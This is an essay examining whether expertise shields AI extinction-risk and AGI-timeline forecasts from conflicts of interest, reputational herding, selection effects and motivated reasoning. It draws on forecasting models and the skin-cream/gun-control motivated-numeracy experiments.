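# Does expertise protect AI risk forecasts from motivated reasoning and status incentives?

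## What it would mean for expertise to protect a forecast

AI risk forecasts are estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to do serious harm, and how soon. The gravest forecasts are about human extinction or people permanently losing control of their affairs. Most forecasts come from people who build AI, study it or campaign about it, so the forecaster's income, standing or life's work usually depends on the subject of the forecast. Whether knowledge protects a person's judgement under such conditions is a much older question than AI, and psychologists, economists and philosophers have all studied it.

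In September 2026, Evan Hubinger publicly estimated the chance that AI will kill everyone: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Hubinger leads alignment science, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He was agreeing with a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned with a warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported the exchange. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) added that Hubinger thought current risks were low. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any person.

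Some people respond to estimates like this by saying that he ought to know, since he works on the problem every day. VandeHei and Allen thought it reckless to ignore insiders who see models before the public does. Others respond that he has a stake. Serazio (2026) argued in the *Fortune* article *AI “might kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can double as advertising for a very powerful product. But it is hard to tell which way his stake would push his estimate. Anthropic was then preparing its initial public offering, and the warning threatened to complicate it, according to The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*. Both responses could also be correct, because someone can know a great deal and still be biased.

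### Experts, stakes and motives

Hubinger has *expert status*, the recognition as an expert that people gain through credentials, publications, position or the esteem of their peers. This is different from measured skill at forecasting. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical study of how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, draws a similar distinction between objective and reputational experts. An objective expert holds a substantial body of true beliefs about a field, more than the vast majority of people do, and can use them to answer new questions. A reputational expert is someone many people believe to be an objective expert, whether or not they are right. Most of what the public can see about an AI researcher, such as their job, prizes and citations, is evidence of reputation.

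A *conflict of interest* is a stake, usually financial, that gives someone making a judgment a reason to prefer one answer. A *status incentive* is a reward in reputation, attention or position for giving a particular answer. These pressures can push towards either alarm or reassurance. A campaigner who raises money against AI gains from alarm, while an executive with a product to sell may gain from reassurance. A young researcher may benefit from a bold forecast because startling numbers get quoted, while a colleague with an established reputation has reason to stay close to the consensus. The reward does not always depend on how the forecast turns out. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods worked poorly but who prospered by advertising his successful predictions.

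*Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, usually without noticing. A dieter who dislikes the number on the bathroom scale moves the scale to a flatter bit of floor and tries again, but accepts a number they like the first time. Each recheck is sensible on its own. The bias is hard for the dieter to notice because it lies in when they choose to recheck. *Identity-protective cognition* is motivated reasoning that defends the beliefs of one's own group. The motive is to keep one's good standing among friends and colleagues, which a person can want badly even when no money is at stake.

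### Three things "protection" could mean

Expertise could protect a forecast in three ways. It could make experts more accurate, so that their forecasts land closer to the truth than other people's. It could also help them know how accurate they are. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Someone who is often "90% sure" where the keys are, and finds them there nine times in ten, is well calibrated about keys. The common failure is *overconfidence*, which means stating probabilities too extreme, or ranges too narrow, for one's actual accuracy. Finally, expertise could make forecasters more impartial, so that they are less swayed by what they want to be true.

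Knowledge, calibration and impartiality are separate qualities, and a forecaster can have one without the others. A doctor who gets eight diagnoses in ten right is a better diagnostician than a student who gets five, but she is badly overconfident if she claims to be 99% sure each time. Someone who knows only that it rains on three days in ten can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A biased expert can also be a much better guide than an impartial layperson. Suppose the evidence on a new drug supports a 60% chance that it works. A cardiologist paid by the manufacturer might say 70%, while a patient with no stake and no training might say 95% after seeing a persuasive advertisement.

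A finding about one kind of protection does not carry over to the others. If experts predict no better than novices, the reason may be bias, or it may be that nobody can predict the thing in question. Mizrahi makes two separate claims about experts, either of which could be true without the other. An earlier paper of his argued that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements. *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* argues that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

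### Three ways a forecast goes wrong

The simplest distortion is that forecasters say something they don't believe. In the message that VandeHei and Allen reproduced, Coxon alleged that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing for the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. People usually suspect AI companies of the opposite, exaggerating the risk. If Coxon is right, some public risk estimates from inside the industry are lower than what the speakers believe.

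A forecaster may also come to believe sincerely what is convenient. An engineer who has spent ten years on a technology has a motive to find the case for its safety persuasive, and someone who left a good job over its dangers has a motive to find the case for danger persuasive, because the opposite conclusion would make those years, or that sacrifice, look foolish.

The last way a forecast can be distorted is through a *selection effect*, which arises from who enters a group, stays in it or is heard, even if nobody changes their mind. It requires no dishonesty or self-deception. People who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety research. People who fear it most may refuse to work at an AI company, or quit. Reporters call whoever will give them a striking number. Even if everyone in the resulting pool is candid and careful, their average view can still differ considerably from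 that of equally informed people outside it.

At best, expertise could help with some of these more than others. Training might teach people to notice when they are double-checking only the unwelcome results. It gives them no particular reason to tell a journalist the truth, though professional norms may. An individual's knowledge does not help at all against selection, and expert status itself depends on selection, since existing members of a field decide whom to hire, publish and praise.

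### Four positions on whom to believe

The case for deferring to experts rests on the division of labour, since nobody can be competent at everything. Tom Nichols's book *The Death of Expertise* turns the charge of motivated thinking on the public, describing the rejection of expert advice as a way for people to protect fragile egos from hearing that they are wrong. But experts disagree widely about AI risk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared AI models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers who had faced the same survey question, on the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5%. Answers at one end of that range or the other must be far from what the evidence supports, so being an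 AI researcher is not enough to ensure an accurate forecast.

One option is to discount experts' forecasts for their interests. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects to the assumption that because these people make the technology, "surely they know best", and argues that the industry has set the terms of the whole debate. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the usual reply, that experts with no company affiliation and people who gave up company jobs are just as worried. Discounting is also difficult in practice, because a listener who knows that someone has a stake can tell, at most, which way the forecast may lean, but not how far. A listener who corrects by a guessed amount may end up further from the truth than one who left the number alone.

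Some studies link greater *cognitive sophistication*, meaning skill at reasoning as measured by tests of, for instance, numeracy or cognitive reflection (the habit of checking a tempting first answer), to stronger politically motivated reasoning. *Scientists & identity-protective cognition?*, a blog post from the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group on values and risk perception, does not conclude from this that scientists, who have plenty of this skill, are among the worst offenders, because the studies sampled the general public and included too few scientists to show whether being one matters. Professional judgement, the habits of mind that come with training and practice, might protect experts within their own field but not outside it. Or members of a field might converge on a claim because accepting it has become a sign of competence, whether or not it is true. The post calls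 these "competing plausible conjectures", which was a fair verdict on the evidence it had. If protection stops at the edge of an expert's field, it is hard to say whose AI forecasts are protected, because it is unclear which field a forecast of extinction belongs to. Such a forecast requires more than knowing how to train a neural network.

Specialists should surely ignore motives and judge the arguments, because the soundness of an argument does not depend on who gains from it, and even a paid advocate can be right. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI is so dangerous, took roughly this approach when he turned down a public debate, listed his reasons and asked for a reply to them, as his opponent relates in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). Laypeople often cannot do the same, because they turned to experts for lack of confidence in their own opinion.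 Goldman compares them to a juror with two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good his eyesight is. Experts' interests and track records are similar indirect evidence, and a layperson who ignores them may have little else to go on. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what happens when all the experts may be biased, or when nobody can say which ones are, which is close to the position of a member of the public reading about AI risk.

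### Why AI risk is a hard case

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts this figure, which anyone with the same records could recalculate, with *p(doom)*, a term that began as an in-joke among online rationalists in the late 2000s. The term means a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and there are no such records from which to calculate it. People also use the term differently. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that for some "doom" means literal extinction, and for others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Comparing two people's numbers therefore may not show whether they agree.

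Scribner collected named estimates of the probability of doom. The highest is 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. At the low end, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who now runs an AI company, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, estimates 10% to 20% and says that anybody offering such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

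In most fields, experience would reduce the number of bad guesses. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has scored expert predictions for decades, ties each forecast to something measurable, sets a deadline and waits. Harford remarks that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is that everyone will die. Even a decade without catastrophe would teach us very little about which expert to trust. Suppose one expert gives catastrophe a 10% chance this decade, another gives it 1%, and an observer starts out trusting them equally. If no catastrophe happens, the first expert had given that outcome 90% and the second had given it 99%. The odds move to 99 to 90 in favour of the second expert, and the observer's trust in that expert rises from 50% to about 52%. Now suppose the same two experts forecast rain for a hundred days, one giving it a 10% chance every day and the other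 1%, and it rains on ten of those days. If each day counts as a separate trial, the odds in favour of the 10% forecaster come to nearly two million to one.

Feedback from events matters for motives as well as accuracy. A weather forecaster who shades the chance of rain to please the audience gets complaints within the week. Someone who shades a p(doom), in either direction, may go a whole career without events correcting them. In the meantime, their only feedback comes from colleagues, employers and readers, whose approval may be what biased the estimate. A partial solution is to forecast smaller AI disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives, which people can observe and which may provide some evidence about larger ones. Harford describes such a project, in which Tetlock takes part.

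### What different kinds of evidence can show

Economic models of incentives show which way a reward should push a forecaster and when honest forecasting is in the forecaster's interest. The standard way to align the two is a *proper scoring rule*, under which honest probabilities earn the best expected score. Models cannot show whether people actually respond to the reward, but experiments can. In one design, researchers give everyone the same study but reverse its result for half of them. If participants rate the study's methods by whether they like the result, their prior commitments have shaped their judgement. These experiments are less realistic than field evidence, because the volunteers are often laypeople whose careers don't depend on the answer, and experiments on professionals tend to use invented cases.

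Records of experts with money or reputation at stake reflect real pressures, but those pressures weren't randomly assigned. A company may hire a scientist because he already agreed with it, in which case his pay and opinion are linked even though the pay didn't change his mind. Long-range predictions in other fields have known outcomes, unlike most AI risk forecasts, but a poor record may reflect a hard subject more than a biased forecaster. Surveys of AI researchers reach the right people, but their answers about extinction can't yet be checked for accuracy.

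Forecasts about AI can be checked against what happened on questions that resolve soon. Scoring these forecasts tests both AI specialists and *superforecasters*, people picked for a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two. It can also test the early part of a *timeline*, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. It is still unclear how far success on two-year questions carries over to a p(doom), and much of the disagreement between forecasters depends on this. The conduct of individual experts is mainly evidence of sincerity. Someone who gives up a fortune to issue a warning very probably believes it, but may still have arrived at the belief by motivated reasoning.

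## How careers, funding and reputation could distort a forecast

In a 2019 blog post called "The AI Timelines Scam", Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, argued that money and social pressure push people to forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly everything a person can) will arrive soon. A donor or a government has good reason to pay for preparations if AGI is ten years off, and much less if it is eighty years off, so organisations that forecast an early arrival get the money and the staff. As a sign that the pressure reached beyond a few enthusiasts, Taylor mentioned a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, within ten years.

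According to Taylor, critics suffer for speaking up. Her example was Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had long told the public that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, could not reason. Some researchers replied on Twitter that specialists already knew this and that he was claiming credit for common knowledge. Taylor argued that if specialists did know this, they had reason to expect AGI later, and that the executives in the survey apparently did not know it. One of the researchers she quoted replied that she had left out context, and that Marcus was, if anything, the more optimistic of the two about AGI arriving soon.

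She also objected to people keeping private their reasons for expecting AGI soon. They feared that publishing the reasons would help somebody build it sooner, and one commenter compared this with physicists keeping quiet about whether nuclear weapons were possible. Because outsiders can't check reasons that are kept secret, another commenter suggested a compromise: forecasters could publish their dates and say how much of their confidence rests on arguments they won't share.

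### The same story with the sign reversed

In the comments, Scott Alexander objected to the word "scam" for what might be honest reports of unconsciously biased reasoning. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about dates. But he considered executives' bias irrelevant, because most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked at nonprofits, and many of those Taylor criticised were professors. He also argued that a belief isn't false just because some people hold it for bad reasons.

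His main objection was that Taylor had looked for bias on only one side. Someone could list reasons Americans might be biased towards the Democratic Party, such as family loyalty and campaign advertising, but the list would be worth very little without a similar one for Republicans. He suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would at least detect pressure in both directions.

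Taylor answered that courts hear one-sided cases too, and this doesn't mean anyone can argue anything, because some cases turn out stronger than others. She accepted that there was also pressure towards mainstream opinion, including fairly distant dates for AGI, but said she could not have written an equally compelling essay about it without lying. Another commenter then made a reasonable start on that case, pointing out that many researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after a period of hype, and treated distant dates as the scientifically respectable view. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three of the most eminent people in the field, had publicly played down the prospect of AGI soon.

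The same dispute came up later over risk, when people discussed why AI specialists had given higher estimates than superforecasters. One participant argued that the specialists' jobs and status depended on the risk being high. Another replied that developers profit from playing the risk down, so incentives could also explain a low estimate. The same kind of argument, they added, could equally explain what specialists say about nuclear war or climate change. A third doubted the claim about jobs, because people who work on AI safety have skills that many other employers want, but found the suspicion about status more reasonable.

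The sign-reversal objection is right about what a list of motives can prove, but a listener who knows roughly how strong a motive is can still use it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive soon, and that experts under no pressure would say "soon" 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Hearing one expert say it should raise the listener's confidence to 80%. Now suppose funding tempts experts to say it 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. Their word is then weaker evidence and should raise confidence only to 60%. So if Taylor was right about the pressure, that was a reason to move part of the way back to whatever one believed before hearing the experts, but not a reason to think AGI was far away. If pressure instead discourages experts from saying "soon", so that they say it 40% of the time when it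 is true and only 5% of the time when it is false, hearing it should raise confidence to 89%.

Taylor said she would have written a different post, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for near dates convincing. So her case about motives relied on a judgement about the technology. About six years later, a commenter returned to the thread and admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects. The people talking AI up in 2019 had been right that others underrated it, whatever their incentives. Those incentives may still have influenced them, since a biased forecaster looks good when the bias happens to match the truth.

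### What each role stands to gain

People in different jobs face different temptations, and every job has some on both sides.

| Role | What alarm could bring | What reassurance could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Company employee with shares | A reputation for building something very powerful; rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow | A higher share price, easier sales, lighter regulation and a clear conscience about the job |
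| Safety nonprofit | Donations, recruits and a hearing from governments | A success to show donors; better relations with AI companies |
| Academic | Grants, press attention and work as an adviser | Respect from colleagues who distrust hype; less damage to the field if the excitement collapses |
| Professional critic | News coverage as a convert; a new audience among people who want regulation | Readers and speaking invitations from people tired of hype |

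Company employees gain from alarm through the advertising effect that Serazio described. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues more broadly that boosters and people who warn of extinction both reinforce the same picture of AI as supremely capable. It quotes OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, which mentioned enormous benefits and enormous damage in a single sentence. Academics and nonprofits gain more directly. As one of Taylor's commenters put it, think tanks and universities sell guidance, and a technology with great opportunities and great risks is an excellent advertisement for it.

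The table does not show how strong each incentive is. An employee whose shares are worth millions may still care more about what colleagues think. Economists have found it easier to model reputation than to weigh it against money. In their models, concern for reputation usually pushes people towards or away from what others are saying, which is different from pushing them towards alarm or reassurance.

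### A score that makes honesty pay

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 10% chance. The *Brier score*, a common proper scoring rule, is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who says 10% scores 0.81 if the event occurs and 0.01 if it does not, which averages 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster reports *r*, the average cost is

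*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The first part comes from the event's uncertainty, and nobody can reduce it. The second part is a penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when the report equals the true chance.

Small distortions add little to the penalty. If a forecaster believes the risk is 10%, reporting 20% or zero raises the average penalty from 0.09 to 0.10. If an audience likes alarm, and each added percentage point brings the forecaster attention worth 0.002 on the same scale, the best report is 20%, because the extra ten points gain 0.02 in attention and add only 0.01 to the penalty. If the audience rewards calm equally well, the best report is zero. A proper scoring rule therefore guarantees honesty only from people who care solely about their score, and hardly anyone who publishes a p(doom) is scored.

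### Why a shared prize makes forecasters bold

Public attention often works like a prize shared by everyone who was right. Suppose twenty pundits all know that an event has a 10% chance of happening. Each must predict yes or no, and those who turn out to be right split the prize equally. If nineteen say no and the twentieth joins them, the twentieth has a 90% chance of winning a twentieth of the prize, which is worth 0.9 ÷ 20 = 0.045 on average. Saying yes instead gives a 10% chance of winning the whole prize, which is worth 0.10 on average. The twentieth pundit therefore does better by predicting an event that they think is very unlikely.

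This depends on the number of rivals. Against a single rival who says no, a pundit can expect 0.45 from the honest answer and 0.10 from saying yes. Saying yes becomes the better choice only against more than eight such rivals. The twenty pundits won't all say yes, because each would then expect only 0.005. The contest settles with two saying yes and eighteen saying no. Each then expects 0.05, and none gains by switching. Two in twenty is 10%, so the panel's split matches the true odds even though no pundit has stated them. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, cite earlier models with the same pattern, in which a very large number of equally informed forecasters spread their guesses in proportion to the probabilities.

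Their own model also gives each forecaster some private evidence. Say the consensus is that AGI will arrive in 20 years, one forecaster's own research points to 10, and both are equally reliable. An honest forecaster averages them and says 15. In a winner-take-all contest, the same person says a little under 14, because moving slightly away from one's best guess hardly changes the chance of being right but leaves fewer people to share the prize with. A forecaster whose research pointed to 30 years would say just over 26 instead of 25. A bold forecast can therefore be alarming or reassuring, depending on where the consensus is. Among people who mostly say 20%, a p(doom) of 90% and a p(doom) of 0.1% both stand out.

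Something similar happens with probabilities. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarises a game-theory paper co-authored by Robert Winkler, in which forecasters who want to beat one another state extreme probabilities and so look overconfident. The suggested remedy is for decision-makers to move experts' probabilities back towards 50%. That would help with a competitive forecaster who privately thinks 70% and says 90%, but it would add to the distortion when someone has already lowered their estimate from 90% to 70% to avoid sounding like a crank.

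### Why reputation can make them cautious

Concern for reputation can also have the opposite effect. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who ignore valuable private information and copy each other's investments to protect their standing in the job market. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, explain the model with two managers who decide one after the other. Each may be able or not, and neither they nor their employers know which. Able managers see the same useful clue about the investment, while the others see only noise. Agreement is a sign of ability even when both managers turn out to be wrong, because a single misleading clue could have fooled two able people.

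Some numbers make the temptation clearer. Suppose half of all managers are able, an able manager's clue is right 80% of the time, and good and bad investments are equally common. An audience that takes each decision at face value should put the second manager's chance of being able as follows:

| The second manager | Chance of being able |
|---|---|
| was right, like the first | 65% |
| was right, but the first was wrong | 53% |
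| was wrong, like the first | 46% |
| was wrong, but the first was right | 13% |

Now the second manager sees a clue that contradicts the first manager's decision. The two clues cancel out, so either choice is equally likely to be right. Copying gives an average rating of about 56%, and dissenting gives 33%. An audience that recognizes this incentive will learn nothing from the copying and leave the rating at 50%, which is still better than 33%. A junior researcher who doubts the prevailing view of AI risk, in either direction, is in much the same position, since a career can survive being wrong along with the whole department.

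The assumption that able people see the same clue is mostly unnecessary. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that copying also arises when clues are independent, except when the starting odds are exactly balanced. Once public evidence leans one way, someone with a weak contrary clue expects to look more able by siding with the public evidence. In a long enough line of managers, copying eventually begins whatever the starting odds.

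Forecasters can herd toward the consensus even when they have no colleague to copy. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2006 model, the audience rates forecasters on how good their private evidence seems to have been. The forecaster in the earlier example weighs a 20-year consensus against private evidence for 10 years, and honestly expects AGI in 15. If they say 15, the audience can work out that their private evidence pointed to 10. But they expect the truth to be about 15, so they expect that evidence to look wrong by five years. They would rather the audience thought it had pointed to 15, so they have to say 17.5, halfway between 15 and the consensus.

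This trick stops working once the audience expects it. If everyone discounts a forecast of 17.5, the forecaster has a reason to say something else, and the model has no stable outcome in which forecasters reveal everything they know. In one stable outcome, they communicate only "sooner than the consensus" or "later". If the consensus has a standard deviation of ten years, listeners can translate those two messages into about 14 years and about 26 years, but they can't learn anything more precise, so the forecaster's wish to look well informed has made the forecast less informative. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that *The Economist* once reported surprisingly good economic forecasts from a sample of London dustmen, who presumably had no forecasting reputation to protect.

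Some people notice the pressure to conform in themselves. One AI sceptic put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 10,000, and wrote in an online discussion that only a desire to herd towards other people's predictions tempted them to give a higher figure.

People who care only about being right can also copy each other. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe an *information cascade*, in which people choose one after another and each sees the earlier choices but not the clues behind them. Once one option leads by two, the next person follows it whatever their own clue suggests, and so does everyone after them. A hundred people who agree may therefore know barely more than the first few did. If each clue is right 55% of the time, the crowd ends up wrong about 43% of the time, barely better than the 45% error rate of one person alone. If people could see each other's clues, later arrivals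 would almost always choose correctly.

In a stock market, prices can prevent a cascade because buying raises the price, which makes it more attractive to act on contrary information. P(doom) estimates have no price to provide this check. Agreement among AI experts might therefore come from independent study, fear for their reputations, or sensible people deferring to each other. Readers can't tell these apart from the probabilities alone, so published reasons are more useful here.

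### Which pull wins

Most experts want to be both respected and noticed. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) models the two motives together. Forecasters who care mostly about seeming well informed shade their forecasts towards the consensus, while those who care mostly about beating others exaggerate their differences from it. The two effects cancel only at one exact balance between the motives, so a forecaster who has both would be fairly unlikely to give an honest forecast.

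A listener who knew a forecaster's motives precisely could undo the distortion, but one who guesses the motive wrongly will correct in the wrong direction. Suppose a forecaster says that AGI is 16 years away when the consensus is 20, and their private evidence is as reliable as the consensus. Their best guess is 16 if they are honest, nearly 17 if they are competing for a prize, and 12 if they are shading toward the consensus for an audience that takes them at face value. Studies of financial analysts don't settle which motive to expect, since some find herding and others find its opposite.

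The cautious result assumes that forecasters know no more about their own ability than the audience does. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that people who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate. Better evidence justifies moving further from the consensus, so a forecast far from it looks like a sign of talent, and others may make such forecasts to look talented too. The temptation is the same whether or not a forecaster's confidence is justified, and an AI researcher who has won several prizes has good reason to feel confident.

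None of these reputational pressures favours alarm over reassurance. In the mixed model of Marinovic and colleagues, the errors average out to zero because people whose evidence points up and people whose evidence points down distort their forecasts by the same rule. A consistent bias in one direction needs a different motive, such as a company manager's wish for investors to think well of the firm. Correcting AI risk forecasts therefore involves two separate problems. Owning shares, relying on donations or being committed to a cause can bias the average forecast, while wanting respect or attention makes forecasts cluster together or spread apart. A group's average forecast could be unbiased even if the individual forecasts gave a very misleading picture of how much the forecasters disagree.

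### When nobody will check in time

All of these incentives change if the answer comes after the forecaster has retired. In the Brier score example, suppose there is only a 10% chance that anybody will score the forecast during the forecaster's career. The expected penalty for saying 20% instead of 10% then falls from 0.01 to 0.001, while the audience's reward still arrives straight away. The same reward that moved the best report from 10% to 20% now moves it to 100%. Real audiences would presumably stop listening well before that, but the exaggeration would then be limited mostly by what they will tolerate and very little by the facts.

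In models where concern for reputation makes forecasters cautious, they become more cautious when outcomes arrive late or never. Marinovic and colleagues note that if the audience never saw the outcome, forecasters who cared only about reputation would simply repeat the consensus to hide how noisy their own evidence was. Expecting the forecast to be checked against the outcome reduces this tendency but doesn't eliminate it. They also cite a finding that analysts herd more when they forecast further ahead. If these models are right, experts asked about the risk of extinction should cluster around whatever figure is already respectable.

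Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, reach a different result for people who make repeated decisions about the same thing. Their manager wants to look like a fast learner, so he exaggerates new information at first but later becomes too reluctant to change course. Suppose a new study on AI risk appears. A quick learner can judge it well and rightly raises their estimate from 10% to 40%. A slower learner judges it less reliably and should move only to 20%, but moving to 40% makes them look quick. Five years later, better evidence suggests 15%. Going back down would suggest that the first reading was poor, so the person who wants to look quick stays near 40%. A newcomer who had started by announcing 1% would have the same reason to stay near 1%.

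The age pattern may reverse when the audience eventually learns the answer. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that young managers, who don't yet know how good they are, should be cautious, and that older ones should exaggerate. They attribute the contrast with Prendergast and Stole to that paper's setting, where one person makes repeated public decisions about a fixed fact that stays hidden. A p(doom) restated every year fits that setting quite well, but a forecast of next year's AI capabilities does not. The same young researcher could therefore have reason to be cautious when forecasting next year's capabilities but overly bold when stating a p(doom).

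An expert can also exaggerate to help the audience. In a model of stock-market bubbles by the economist Harrison Hong and co-authors, some advisers understand a new technology, while others, the "old-fogies", can only give forecasts that are too low. The first group inflate their forecasts to show that they are not old-fogies, because investors who know whom to trust will do better in future. Smart investors allow for the exaggeration, but naive ones take the forecasts literally. An AI researcher who wants officials to take the subject seriously could easily reason the same way and exaggerate either the benefits or the dangers.

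Undeserved reputations may take a long time to correct. *Pundits and Quacks* (Rudiger and Vigier, 2014) models traders who decide whether to follow a financial expert's advice, and whose choices gradually reveal how good the expert is. This feedback can break down completely in the medium run, so that low-ability experts keep their reputations and go on moving prices, although their low ability almost always becomes apparent in the long run. Events provide so little feedback on AI risk forecasts that a forecaster's whole career could pass before an undeserved reputation is corrected.

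### How honest people can produce a skewed field

The people discussed so far all had something to gain from a distorted answer. A selection effect can also distort forecasts, sometimes by a lot, even when nobody has such a motive. Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed people have thought about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and 400 put it at 1%, 300 at 5%, 200 at 10%, 80 at 30% and 20 at 60%. Their average is 7.5%. Suppose the evidence also supports 7.5%, so their individual errors cancel out.

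In this example, only people who think the chance is at least 10% consider the problem worth a career. That leaves 300 potential AI safety researchers, whose average estimate is about 19%. If only one in ten of them joins the field, the average stays about the same, provided that those who join are typical of the 300. A journalist who wants a striking quotation and calls only those at 30% or above will hear an average of 36%, even though everyone has given an honest estimate.

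Selection can just as easily make a group's forecasts lower. Suppose an AI company hires from the same 1,000 people, and everyone who puts the risk at 30% or above refuses to work there. The remaining 900 average 4.3%. The company's staff and the safety researchers would each find their own colleagues reasonable and the other group strange, and each could attribute the gap to the other's funding. Neither group is dishonest in this example, so a listener would be wrong to discount their forecasts for dishonesty.

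If evidence brought everyone's estimates closer to 7.5%, people would disagree less, so selection would have less effect and the two groups' estimates would converge. The AI researchers in Kauk's comparison were far from such agreement.

The gap between the two groups could come from expertise rather than selection. The safety researchers may average 19% because years of studying the problem taught them something the other 700 people missed. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to ask people for their estimates before they enter the field and again after they have worked in it.

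## Experiments on whether cleverness helps people rationalise

Funding and reputation can bias an AI forecaster towards a convenient answer. A capable forecaster might notice the bias and correct for it, but might also be better at rationalising, which means finding respectable reasons for a conclusion they already wanted. Experts sometimes do this when they excuse a failed prediction. Psychologists have tested both possibilities, mostly by giving people data with one correct interpretation and checking whether they get it wrong more often when that interpretation is unwelcome.

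### The skin-cream problem

The best-known of these experiments appears in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, by Kahan, Dawson and colleagues. In spring 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study. Some participants read about a new cream for skin rashes. Doctors had given it to one group of patients but not to another, and two weeks later counted how many patients' rashes had improved in each group.

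| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. Most people take one of two shortcuts, both of which suggest that the cream works. Some compare the 223 users who improved with the 75 who got worse, but rashes often clear up on their own. Others compare the 223 with the 107 non-users who improved, but far more people used the cream than went without it. Users actually did worse than non-users, since 74.8% of the 298 users got better, compared with 83.6% of the 128 non-users.

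*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* explains that the shortcuts are tempting because people have had far more practice comparing whole numbers than fractions. Kahan and his co-authors chose the four numbers so that both shortcuts would fail. They also gave some participants the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reverses the right answer without changing the arithmetic. In that version, 223 users got worse and 75 got better, and the shortcuts make the cream look harmful, although 25.2% of users improved and only 16.4% of non-users did.

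Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, which covers both skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully. Some of the questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but most people want to say 10. Only 13% of the 1,750 Americans tested in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) got that question right.

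Even in the top half of the numeracy scale, only 48% of people solved the skin-cream problem. Among those who got at least seven of the nine numeracy questions right, roughly the top tenth, 75% did. Political views made no meaningful difference to whether people solved it.

### The same numbers about guns

Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The rows were cities with and without a ban, and the columns were cities where crime had fallen or risen. With 223 in the "crime fell" column, people using the shortcuts would conclude that the ban worked, although crime was less likely to fall in cities that had one. With the column headings swapped, they would conclude that the ban backfired, although it helped.

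This time political views mattered a great deal. Kahan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers and compared liberal Democrats with conservative Republicans. Among people who got three numeracy questions right, those who would welcome the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those who would not. The gap was 45 points among people who got seven right.

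The extra 20 points came almost entirely from people who disliked the shortcut's answer. When the correct answer was welcome, highly numerate conservatives beat less numerate ones by 21 points, and highly numerate liberals beat less numerate ones by 32. When the correct answer was unwelcome, the advantage shrank to 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, too little to distinguish from chance. Kahan and his co-authors concluded that numerate partisans stop at the shortcut if they like its answer and do the arithmetic if they don't. Less numerate partisans may dislike the shortcut's answer just as much, but they can't work out the correct one.

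This result became known as *motivated numeracy*, and people often cite it as proof that intelligence makes bias worse. But the 20-point growth behind that claim had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

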